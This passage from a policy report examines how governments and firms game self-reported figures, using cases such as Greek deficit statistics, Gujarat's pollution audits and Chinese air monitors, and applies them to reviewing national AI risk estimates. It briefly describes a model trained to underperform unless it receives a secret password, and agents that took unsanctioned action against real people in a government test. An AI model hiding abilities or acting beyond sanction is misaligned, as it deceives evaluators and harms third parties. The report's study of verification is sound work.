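| Fine as a share of GDP | 0.002% | 0.007% |
| Maximum fine | About €2.1 billion | About €740 million |

The fines came to about 40 cents per inhabitant in Spain and about three euros in Austria. Spain's fine was 1% of the roughly €1.9 billion that had gone unreported there, and Austria's was a little over 2% of roughly €1.2 billion. Spain's public debt was about as large as its annual output, so an interest rate two thousandths of a percentage point lower would have saved it as much as the fine in a single year. A penalty deters only if it outweighs the gain after allowing for the chance of escaping detection, and these fines were probably too small to do that.

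Low fines make more sense for negligence than for fraud, and the publicity may have hurt more than the money. A national government also has more difficulty preventing errors in a region's accounts than in its own. But neither case tested the system against the problem that had prompted it, a finance ministry knowingly sending false figures. In such a case, the other governments would have to vote for a much larger fine against a fellow member.

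### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greece replaced its statistics office with a formally independent agency, ELSTAT. Andreas Georgiou, a statistician from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), became its president in August 2010 and published the revised figures that November. Some of the agency's staff accused him and other officials of inflating the 2009 deficit, and prosecutors brought criminal charges in 2013, according to Protothema's *Prosecutor says Greece’s former statistics boss is guilty* (2017). His accusers believed the higher figure had helped push Greece into its bailout and the austerity that came with it.

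The dates count heavily against the accusation. The first bailout was agreed in May 2010, three months before Georgiou took office. The deficit for 2009 already stood at 13.6% of GDP, and his revision raised it to 15.4%. Even without his revision, the deficit was more than four times the limit. Eurostat accepted his figures, after refusing for a year to validate those of his predecessors. In 2017, the European Central Bank declared "full confidence" in the agency's statistics since 2010 (Protothema's *Tsakalotos* (2017)). The accusers were right that politics can raise a reported deficit as well as lower it, as the hospital item shows, but that case predates Georgiou.

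No court convicted Georgiou, the former head of the Hellenic Statistical Authority, of inflating the deficit, but the case stayed open for years. In 2018, a prosecutor was still recommending a trial on felony charges, over objections from EU officials who thought Georgiou had done his job (in.gr's *Third trial possible for former Hellenic Statistical Authority chief Georgiou* (2018)).

A court acquitted Georgiou of breach of duty in December 2016 (Greek Reporter's *Former ELSTAT chief Georgiou acquitted for criminal breach of duty* (2016)), but an appeal court convicted him in 2017 because he had not put the revised figures to a vote of ELSTAT's board. It gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence. The prosecution's argument had some merit because a board can catch a president's mistakes, but a board can also vote for a convenient deficit figure. Georgiou relied on the European Statistics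 Code of Practice, which gives the head of a statistics office sole responsibility for deciding on methods and releases.

In March 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial on this charge. The court did not decide whether he should have held a vote. The Greek government challenged the ruling in June and withdrew the challenge in July, according to Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association. In August 2025, ISI (2025), the international association of statisticians, welcomed a decision by the Greek Supreme Court to reopen the case.

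Georgiou also lost a slander suit brought by a former ELSTAT executive. In a 2014 press release, he had asked why he was being prosecuted for figures that Eurostat accepted, when the courts had never investigated the earlier, faulty ones. A court found him guilty of simple slander, which in Greece covers true statements if they damage someone's reputation. Xafa, an economist and one of his prominent supporters, wrote in *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT’s Andreas Georgiou continues* that he faced the confiscation of his property if he did not pay compensation. The Supreme Court annulled the slander ruling in May 2023.

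Georgiou's case will teach officials who consider correcting a flattering national figure that foreign approval offers little protection at home. Eurostat validated his numbers but could not prevent his prosecution in Greece. Correcting the figures was also riskier than falsifying them. Georgiou spent more than a decade in court over figures that Eurostat accepted, while Xafa complains that nobody investigated the false ones. The Commission had recommended in 2010 that senior officials sign for the data they supply. Signing makes false reporting riskier, but it also makes it easier for a government to pursue an official whose honest data it dislikes. States that ask officials to sign AI risk estimates will need to protect those who sign a high one.

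### Senegal's hidden debt

Senegal shows how a lender responds to false figures when it can withhold money. In September 2024, a newly elected government accused its predecessor of hiding public debt, and the IMF later put the misreported amount at more than $11 billion. The IMF froze a $1.8 billion loan programme (Polity's *Senegal agrees to restore debt sustainability in return for IMF programme* (2026)), a far heavier sanction than the European fines. The Republic of Senegal's *First presentation under the IMF’s Good Offices* (2026) puts the debt at about 73% of GDP before an audit and 112% after it, though the first figure is for mid-2024 and the second for the end of the year. Both ratios are lower than those published earlier because they use a new estimate of GDP, which for 2025 is 20% higher than the old one. The IMF had approved the frozen programme in June 2023 based on the false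 data. Its mission chief, Edward Gemayel, later spoke of shared responsibility but added, "We are not auditors" (Afrique XXI's *Senegal’s Hidden Debt and the IMF’s Blind Spots*). On 1 September 2026, IMF staff and the government agreed on a new loan of about $2.2 billion. The IMF's board must still approve it and decide whether to waive early repayment of money that Senegal received on false figures. By 12 November, the National Assembly had rejected the revised 2026 budget (Ka (2026), in *Sénégal : après les rejets du PLFR 2026 et du Budget 2027*), and the IMF was insisting that Senegal complete its budget framework, resolve the hidden-debt issues and secure financing from other partners before it would approve the loan (Ncube (2026), in *IMF Says Senegal Must Finish Budget for Loan*). The government that disclosed the debt has spent two years without the frozen loan because of its predecessor's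 figures, which gives other governments that discover hidden debt a reason to keep quiet.

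## What the cases share, where they differ and what deterred gaming

| Case | Move used | Who gained | How it came to light | How long that took | What changed | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto forest accounting | Reference levels that assumed large harvests | Governments that could claim credits | Campaigners compared the levels with past sinks, and scientists later checked the harvests | The levels looked lenient before they took effect in 2013; the harvest study came in 2018 | A cap on credits, then EU levels based on past practice | The cap held, but the EU has dropped reference levels for 2026–2030 |
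| EU forest rules | Favourable data for past years, then generous technical corrections | Governments that would otherwise owe debits | The European Commission's own review | Under two years, before the levels took effect | The Commission recalculated five levels | Unclear until countries submit final corrections in 2027 |
| Joint Implementation credits | Inflated baselines and doubtful claims to be additional | Project developers and intermediaries | Researchers sampled public project documents | Seven years from the first credited year | The EU restricted Russian and Ukrainian credits in 2013 | The scheme was practically dormant by 2015 |
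| Diesel tests | Flattering test preparation, weaker controls on the road, and Volkswagen's software | Carmakers, and authorities that earned fees | A university team measured cars on the road | Eight years from the ban on defeat devices to Volkswagen's admission | Road tests, declared software strategies and new Commission powers | Early road results were good; most checks on cars in use were too new to judge |
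| Greek deficits | A currency swap, and figures that officials knew were wrong | Governments in office | New governments revised their predecessors' figures | Up to four years for the deficits, nine before Eurostat acted on the swap | Audit powers and fines | Eurostat accepted the later figures, but Greece prosecuted the official who published them |

### The pattern and its exceptions

Most of the gaming exploited choices that negotiators had left open. The Kyoto countries let each government propose its own forest reference level, Track 1 let host countries write their own crediting rules, and the EU banned defeat devices without telling officials how to look for them. Choices became harder to exploit once negotiators fixed them, as the EU later did with the years that counted as past forest practice.

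In each case, the party that supplied the figures had a stake in them. That party was the government for forests and deficits, and a company for credits and diesel cars, where the government approved figures it had little incentive to question. In a national AI estimate, both the government and the companies supplying figures would have a stake in them.

Official reviewers mostly checked that the figures agreed with each other and with the stated method. The Kyoto review teams could not question a planned harvest, and Eurostat had no power to look for fraud. The Commission's forest review was the exception, because it could replace a government's figure with its own.

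Campaigners and academics exposed most of the rest. But in Greece, and later in Senegal, newly elected governments revealed the errors of the ones they had replaced. An incoming government has access to the files and a motive to publish them. It also has a motive to exaggerate, and other countries have to wait for an election to learn of the errors.

The cases differ most in whether anyone could measure the disputed quantity again. Engineers can drive a car and collect its exhaust, so Volkswagen had to explain a specific gap between two measurements. Nobody can observe what harvest a government actually intended, or whether a factory would have upgraded without credits. An AI estimate contains both kinds of quantity. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat a capability test, but they can't count the groups that might attempt an attack.

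### What a list of scandals leaves out

All five cases are known because somebody found the gaming. Honest reporting rarely attracts an investigation, so the list can't be used to estimate how often states game a common method. It also leaves out undiscovered gaming, so the delays in the table probably understate how long detection takes. And it makes review look weaker than it is, because it omits cases where a reviewer deterred a government from misreporting its figures.

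Studies that test a whole population for gaming avoid some of this bias. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 air pollution monitors across the United States for signs that local authorities had shut them down strategically, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. That suggests a real but limited problem, although their method would not catch other ways of distorting a reading.

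### When understating pays

A state that cares only about the expected result has no reason to understate its figure if

(chance of review) × (chance that review finds it) × (loss if found) > gain from understating

Suppose that reviewers examine every estimate every year, that they detect an understatement 20% of the time, and that the understatement is worth 100 to the state. The expected loss is 1 × 0.2 × the loss if found, so the loss if found must exceed 500 to deter the understatement. That figure has to include all the state's losses, such as repaying the gain, a fine, lost access to a market and damage to its reputation.

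Reviewers can lower this requirement by reopening old estimates. If they review the same estimate once a year for five years, with a 20% chance of finding the problem each time, their chance of finding it at least once rises to 67%, and a loss of about 150 is enough. This works only if the reviews are independent. A team that repeats the same checks on the same documents will probably miss the same problem each time.

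States rarely face losses on this scale. Gaming breaks no rule, so it often carries no formal penalty. When a state has broken a rule, other governments usually have to vote to punish it, and they may worry about their own figures. The EU fined Spain and Austria only small sums. A state can also leave the agreement or decline the next round of limits, as Russia and Japan did under the Kyoto Protocol after 2012, so the most an agreement can make a state lose is roughly the value of its membership. The loss may also come too late to affect the ministers who benefited from a low figure, since they have often left office by the time anyone corrects it.

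Governments can arrest their own officials for falsifying data, but no one can arrest a finance ministry to enforce a treaty. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that five local environmental officials in Xi'an were arrested after stuffing cotton yarn into air-quality detectors.

If the loss is small, negotiators have to reduce the gain, as the Kyoto countries did when they capped forest credits, or raise the chance of detection. The evidence for the second approach is better from pollution control than from treaties.

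### Gujarat's auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, as developers did under Joint Implementation. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees on average. At most plants, the measurements alone should have cost more than that, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

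Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They randomly selected about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to use it for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, giving the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

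The engineers also rechecked some of the plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of the dust readings in a narrow band just under the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not just from better auditors.

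Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water and mostly at the dirtiest plants. The estimate falls to 0.11 if the researchers limit the influence of a few very high readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report.

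Those penalties already existed. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. The experiment made detection more likely in a place that already had serious penalties, which most international agreements lack. Rechecking a sample also works better on auditors than it would on states. An auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have about a 90% chance of having at least one rechecked, while a state that files one estimate a year gives reviewers only one chance a year to catch it.

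The researchers introduced the parts of the system together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts need each other, because randomly assigned auditors on a low fee would still skip the measurements, and auditors on a high fee but without rechecks could keep the fee and accept a side payment too. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this part mattered, but that comparison was not randomized.

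Gujarat kept the parts of the experiment that were easiest to run. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The regulator also fixed auditors' fees, but by 2019 it had not introduced the on-site rechecks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Instead, officials read through the audit reports, the sort of consistency check that failed in the Kyoto reviews. The experiment does not show that this reduced version works. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

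### Pollution on the days when nobody measures

A recheck is useful only if the party being checked can't prepare for it. In the United States, many sites measure particle pollution on one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates before the year begins. The agency uses the measurements to decide whether a county meets the national limits. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal approval for almost all highway projects.

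Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to check pollution on the other five days. Air around these sites contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. Sites that measured every day showed no gap, and the gap disappeared when a monitor was retired. Nothing else in nature or industry follows a six-day cycle, so the schedule is by far the most likely cause.

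The average gap of 1.6% combines counties that had a reason to game their readings with counties that didn't. The gap was over 7% in counties whose recent readings were close to the limit, and almost zero where the air had been good. The auditors in Gujarat also put most of their invented dust readings just under a limit. If states agree on a tolerable level of AI risk, reviewers should look hardest at estimates slightly below it.

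None of the readings was false, and much of the behaviour was probably lawful. For example, local governments were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. Zou found that pollution fell below its normal level on monitored days and did not simply move to other days, so the schedule did bring some cleaner air, but only on monitored days.

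The EPA could have prevented this with daily measurements, which cost about $41,000 per site a year, compared with $21,000 for measuring every sixth day. The less frequent schedule saved about $12 million a year in total. Random dates would have been cheaper than daily measurement, but the agency had chosen a fixed cycle because a random one was harder to administer.

### How Chinese cities responded to each reform

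China's central government has closed one loophole in its air quality data after another since 2012, and local officials have kept finding new ones. City officials' promotion depends partly on clean air. Their own environmental bureaus used to collect the readings and send them to the capital, where nobody checked them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number.

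Between 2012 and 2014, the government connected the monitoring stations to a system that transmits readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the readings just before and after each city's changeover. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particle pollution, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The PM10 instruments and measurement method had not changed, and satellites recorded no jump that would suggest the air had suddenly become dirtier.

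The researchers could estimate the effect separately for 74 cities, and found statistically significant underreporting in 33. If every city had reported honestly, chance would have produced about two such results. Some of the other 41 may also have underreported, because a small distortion is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather. These cities weren't chosen because of a scandal, so 33 out of 74 is a better guide than the five international cases to how common underreporting can become when officials have a stake in the numbers they report and nobody checks them. Poorer and more polluted cities underreported more, as Greenstone and colleagues also found.

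After monitoring was automated, cities cleaned the air around the monitors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, found that pollution within three kilometres of a station fell 3.2% relative to unmonitored areas, but did not fall significantly across whole cities. The difference between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before. They also found official documents from 72 cities that openly described special measures near the monitors, such as traffic restrictions and limits on burning coal. Cruder methods continued too, including the cotton yarn in Xi'an and water sprayed near the sensors.

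In 2016, the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It gave each firm cities in several provinces and paid the firms itself, so the arrangement shared some of the features that worked in Gujarat. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2025) finds from procurement records that cities responded by giving the firms other work. In a given quarter, the chance that a city had signed a contract with the firm that ran its monitors rose by about 17 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. Only cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion did this. After signing, these cities' stations reported 3.3–5% less pollution, while satellite readings did not change significantly.

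Cities chose when to sign the contracts. Satellite estimates also follow ground readings only loosely, so they could have missed a small real improvement. But Fisman and colleagues found that cities penalized fewer polluting companies near the monitors after signing, which is hard to explain if tougher enforcement was improving the air. Choosing and paying reviewers centrally is not enough if the party under review can offer them other business. The government could have banned such contracts, but the researchers suspect that fewer firms would then have bid for the monitoring work.

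Even with these later distortions, the reforms evidently left local officials less room to mislead. Automation exposed a gap of 35%, while side contracts seem to have reopened a gap of 3–5%, though the studies measure slightly different things.

The first challenge to the official figures had come in 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine particles from its own monitor. These were more detailed than the official statistics and usually higher, and the public doubts that followed were one reason for the new system. The embassy had no review powers and did not need the city's data.

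### Designing a test that people will try to fake

Economists have also asked how to design a test knowing that some people will cheat. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies an examiner who wants to approve only applicants who meet a standard, and an applicant who wants approval regardless. The applicant can fake a better result, but a larger exaggeration costs more. The main example is a car emissions test.

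Suppose a regulator wants to approve cars that emit no more than 80 milligrams of a pollutant per kilometre. Approval is worth €20 million to a carmaker, and each milligram it hides during the test costs €1 million. If the pass mark is 80, the maker of a car that really emits 95 will hide 15 milligrams, because the €15 million cost is less than the value of approval.

The regulator does better with a pass mark of 60. The dirty car would now have to hide 35 milligrams, which costs more than approval is worth, and the same is true of every car that emits more than 80. A car that emits 75 is clean enough but misses the mark, so its maker spends €15 million to hide 15 milligrams and passes. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification", because the faking lets the regulator approve exactly the right cars. The money is still wasted, though, and some makers of clean enough cars have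 to cheat a little to get the approval they deserve.

If faking is cheaper, no pass mark is strict enough. At €200,000 per milligram, the maker of a car that emits 90 can fake a result of zero for €18 million and still gain €2 million. The regulator's best option is to give a car with an honest result of 90 a 10% chance of approval. Its maker then expects to gain €2 million either way and has no reason to fake. The regulator knowingly approves a few dirty cars so that makers don't fake clean results for the others.

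This theory partly supports the safety margins that some researchers recommend for AI risk thresholds. A stricter limit can keep out a dangerous state that understates its risk, but only if a large understatement is harder or riskier for that state than a small one. A company has to build something to get a better exhaust reading, whereas a government can lower its AI estimate with almost no effort or risk by writing 30 groups of attackers where a neutral panel would write 50.

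In the model, when applicants can fake results without effort or penalty, the examiner learns something useful only by detecting the faking. An examiner who can see how much an applicant has inflated a result can announce in advance that it will discount the result by that amount, which leaves the applicant little to gain. The model assumes that detection is perfect and that the examiner keeps to the announced rules, which is optimistic for a committee of governments. But it suggests that a margin of safety is a poor substitute for reviewers who can examine the inputs.

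Manipulation also limits how much an examiner can learn from repeated tests. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who keeps a worker on probation while deciding whether to hire or fire them. A bad worker can make an effort to pass for a good one, so the employer has to limit how intensive the test is at any moment. An employer who can commit to a plan keeps the test the same throughout, even when nearly certain whether the worker is good or bad. A reviewer with such a plan would not relax its checks on a state merely because the state had a good record.

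### Air samples and a banned gas

The strongest example of detection in an international agreement comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It required countries to end production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, by 2010, and countries reported that they produced none. But in 2018, scientists who sample the atmosphere found that global emissions of the gas were rising. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but that leakage should decline over time, so it was unlikely to be the source of the increase.

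Rigby, Park and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). Two monitoring stations, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, had recorded spikes in the gas when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes had grown since 2012. The scientists used weather data to simulate how plumes travel and worked backwards to where the air came from, as some of them explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei, were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was 40–60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

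The stations could not account for the rest because they detect only what the wind carries to them. Eastern China happened to be upwind of two good instruments, but large parts of the world have no station nearby. An article in The Conversation (2019) called for more stations so that scientists could identify future breaches faster.

A review of the countries' reports would have found nothing wrong, because the reported figures were all zero and therefore consistent with one another. The air samples were decisive because they did not depend on anything China reported. The stations were in other countries, so the Chinese government could not switch them off or clean the air around them. The results gave both an amount and an approximate location, so inspectors knew where to look.

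The air samples could not identify who had made the gas or why. The extra emissions probably came from new, unreported production and use, according to Nature Asia, and such production was illegal under the treaty. Journalists and investigators had reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11, but the study could not determine which industry was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. The samples also do not show that the Chinese government knew its report was wrong, so they are not evidence of gaming or false reporting by the state. Chinese authorities had already found and closed some illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to about their earlier level. This happened without other countries having to prove that China had lied or to fine it.

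## Review arrangements for national AI risk estimates

The fictional country's officials reported 0.0006 expected AI-assisted catastrophes a year. The agreed limit was 0.001, and a neutral panel would have estimated 0.01. The officials chose favourable values for the number of hostile groups (N), the share that make an attempt each year (a), the uplift (u) and the share of attempts that safeguards block (m). Reviewers have no physical measurement, such as an air sample, that would show the total to be too low, so they have to examine the inputs.

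### Default values and outside reruns

Negotiators could write default values for N and a into the method and let a state depart from them only with evidence that reviewers accept. Suppose the defaults match the panel's figures of 50 groups, one in ten of which makes an attempt each year. The officials have only their own reading of the history of terrorism to support 30 groups and one in twenty, so they have to use the defaults. The estimate then rises to 0.002, which is above the limit even before anyone examines the AI.

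An outside team then reruns the capability tests. Suppose the officials got their low uplift by giving their testers little time. An attempt then seemed to succeed 1.2% of the time with AI and 1% without it. With better tools and a larger budget, the outside team concludes that AI raises the success rate to 1.4%. The uplift doubles from 0.002 to 0.004, and the estimate becomes 50 × 0.1 × 0.004 × 0.2 = 0.004.

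| Stage of review | N | a | u | m | Expected catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State's own estimate | 30 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.8 | 0.0006 |
| Default N and a | 50 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| Outside rerun of the tests | 50 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.004 |
| Panel's value for the safeguards | 50 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The state can still dispute the last step, because the strength of a safeguard depends on who attacks it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test in which well-rewarded attackers spent 3,000 hours on an AI system. Many got some harmful answers, but none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to public attack, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A state that wanted a lower risk estimate could cite the first result, and a reviewer could cite the second in reply.

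The reviewers can find the state over the limit without settling this dispute. With the other three inputs corrected, the estimate is 0.02 × (1 − m), so the safeguards would have to block at least 95% of attempts to bring it down to the limit of 0.001, and the state claims they block only 80%.

Defaults are less useful when the true value is worse than the default. Suppose one country has 20 dangerous groups and another has 80. The first submits evidence and uses 20, while the second submits none and uses the default of 50. Together they report 70 groups instead of 100, and neither has broken a rule. Reviewers would therefore need the power to raise a value above the default. States would also bargain over the defaults, as they did over the Kyoto forest caps.

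Rerunning the tests reveals weak elicitation but not a favourable reference level, which is the rate at which attackers are assumed to succeed without AI. If the officials had instead assumed a rate of 1.2%, the outside team would have confirmed their figure of 1.4% with AI, and the uplift would have stayed at 0.002. The method therefore needs a default reference level too.

A rerun can also miss deliberately hidden abilities. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a model whose developers train it to perform poorly unless a request contains a secret password. Reviewers might find the password by inspecting the training code and data, but the code may be the developers' most sensitive information.

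Thorough reruns carry their own risks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. Outside reviewers would want similar conditions, and a state could reasonably ask who would pay for the damage if an agent in their test attacked a hospital.

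### Complete records and missing data

The same incident illustrates the case for publishing all runs. If the institute had published ten of the 122 runs at random, the chance that none of them showed the harmful behaviour would have been about 41%. A tester who wanted to hide the behaviour could have published only runs from the 112 harmless ones. A state that has to publish every run cannot test a model several times and submit only the lowest score.

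Testers often have good reason to repeat a test, such as when a badly worded prompt made the model refuse. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government testers, advises evaluators to record each change to their procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reviewer with that record can see whether the testers stopped improving their prompts as soon as the score began to rise.

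Publishing everything would also give attackers useful material. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's AI safety institute, recommends documenting methods, model settings and uncertainty but withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. A state could follow this advice by publishing the date, model, budget and score of every run and showing the rest only to reviewers.

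A state could still leave a run out of the list. Harack and colleagues describe a partial remedy called a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from a file. The state publishes the string when it makes the record. If it later shows reviewers an altered file, the string will no longer match, but this check can't reveal a bad run for which the state never published a string. Monitoring computer use would hardly help, since a secret round of tests needs far less computing than training a frontier model.

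Some states will refuse to show their records, and the method could prescribe a cautious default for them. For instance, if the officials withheld their safeguard tests, reviewers could assume that the safeguards block only a quarter of attempts. With the other inputs corrected, the estimate would be 0.015, well above the 0.004 that the state's own figure gives. A state with good safeguards would then gain by disclosing its test results.

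The default for withheld results has to be harsher than most of the results that states withhold. If the default assumed that safeguards block 50% of attempts, a country whose safeguards block only 20% would do better by withholding its results. But a harsh default also penalises poor countries that have never run the tests, so negotiators would need to offer them help with testing. It would not deter states from inventing data, because it applies only when data are withheld.

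### Reviewers drawn by lot

The Gujarat experiment supports assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and rechecking their work. For AI, suppose a pool contains 30 qualified reviewers, six of whom would favour a particular state. That state could fill a panel of three entirely from those six if it chose the panel itself, but if the organisers drew the panel by lot, friendly reviewers would hold a majority only about 9% of the time. The odds are the same for six reviewers hostile to the state, so a lottery also gives it some protection against a rival.

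The lottery does not help if most of the pool depends on the same few AI companies for work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may sell services to the developers they test, and that a group of evaluators has proposed minimum conditions covering access, pay and withdrawal from cases. Organisers should also ban side contracts like those that Chinese cities gave the firms running their air monitors, even though this will shrink a pool that is probably already small.

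### Incidents and insiders

Reviewers could compare past estimates with what happened, but a decade without a catastrophe would be little evidence for the state's annual estimate of 0.0006 over the panel's 0.01. Such a decade has about a 99% chance if the state's estimate is right and about a 90% chance if the panel's is.

Failed attempts are more informative. The state's values for N and a imply 1.5 attempts a year, and the panel's imply five. If police recorded ten attempts in two years, reviewers could reject the state's values with some confidence, because under those values the chance of ten or more would be about 1 in 900, if attempts are independent. A low count would be much weaker evidence, because police miss some plots and a government that wants a low estimate also controls the police records.

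Finke calls the absence of incidents weak evidence of safety and points out that people can stage incidents to influence an agreement. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents for 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. States would have to agree on what an incident is before they could use such counts. At the Security Council in September, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua. Clement Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their AI agents do.

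Insiders can provide evidence that no test or database contains. An official who heard a minister ask for a lower attacker count can tell outsiders that the number did not come from an honest disagreement. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which people who would certainly know whether their state was complying regularly visit a neutral site. Each could answer a single yes-or-no question there, and the organisers would release only the combined answers.

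A state could defeat whistleblower programmes by hiding violations from people who might report them, choosing loyal staff or threatening their families. Harack and colleagues therefore expect whistleblowers to be useful in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in armed forces or secret government projects. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

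Baker and colleagues' view seems right. If 20 officials know that an estimate is dishonest and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 64%, compared with 14% if only three know. A handful of people can choose all four inputs to a risk estimate, so few would have to know that it was dishonest. Officials who publish an honest high figure, as Andreas Georgiou did in Greece, also need protection.

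### What happens after a bad review

States seldom penalize each other heavily enough to deter understatement. Under some proposals, the parties to an AI agreement would hold keys that let them switch off each other's computers after a violation. Finke does not count on such a system and expects states to comply mainly for the sake of their reputations.

Negotiators could instead reduce the gain from understating risk. If the reviewers' figure applied during a dispute, the state would have to act on 0.004 until it proved otherwise. Suppose its low figure saves it 20 a year by avoiding safeguards and delayed releases. It would gain 100 from a five-year dispute if its own figure applied in the meantime, but nothing if the reviewers' figure applied. States would have to accept this rule in advance, as EU members did when they let the Commission replace their forest reference levels, but they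 would not have to vote on punishment. The rule would also give careless reviewers a lot of power, so the state would need a quick appeal.

### If military systems stay outside

All these measures apply only to systems that the state has to report. Even if the reviewers won every argument and raised the estimate to 0.01, the true figure would be 0.02 if military systems were as risky as the civilian ones, and the published records would not show the missing half. An outside team cannot rerun tests on an undeclared model, and default values for attackers don't cover military accidents.

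Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. But they suggest that an agreement could allow each state a fixed number of exempt sites or computing jobs. The size of these exemptions would give other states some idea of how much computing goes to the military. If half of a country's large-scale computing were exempt, readers would know that its risk estimate might omit a great deal. They could not correct for this by doubling the estimate, because a small military model may be more dangerous than a large civilian one.

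### What verification proposals could check

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns whether a state has obeyed a rule about its computers, not whether it has estimated a risk fairly. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious work. They reach this view under pessimistic assumptions, including that states can train large models across many small data centres.

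In the main proposal by Harack and colleagues, a state's computers produce cryptographic commitments to the code, data and models they use. The state later reveals these files inside a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and guard. Computers there check that the files match the commitments and run the other side's secret tests on them. Only the results leave the building. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that such a centre faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

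Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking what a state declares and looking for what it has not declared. They outline six largely independent approaches: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The approaches that involve people are available soonest. States will probably be able to evade the three technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

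A state is less likely to evade a review that uses several methods, even if each is imperfect. Harack and colleagues calculate that a state with a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another has a 1% chance of evading both, provided the checks are independent. Checks by two teams that use the same test suite would not be independent.

The research most relevant to a risk estimate is about how to test models. Scher and Thiergart explain that outsiders who evaluate a state's model need to know that they have the right model, that the process is secure for both sides and that the tests are effective. Hardware that runs only mutually approved code could help with the first two, although existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government. Physical inspection can often replace missing technology. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation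 is still young, so states may be unable to verify many important properties of a model even if they solve the security problems.

An estimate therefore combines facts that outsiders could check with judgements that they could only debate.

| Part of the estimate | What outsiders could establish | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| N and a | Recorded plots and arrests | How many groups nobody has noticed |
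| u | Which model ran and how it scored | How much the tested ability would help in a real attack |
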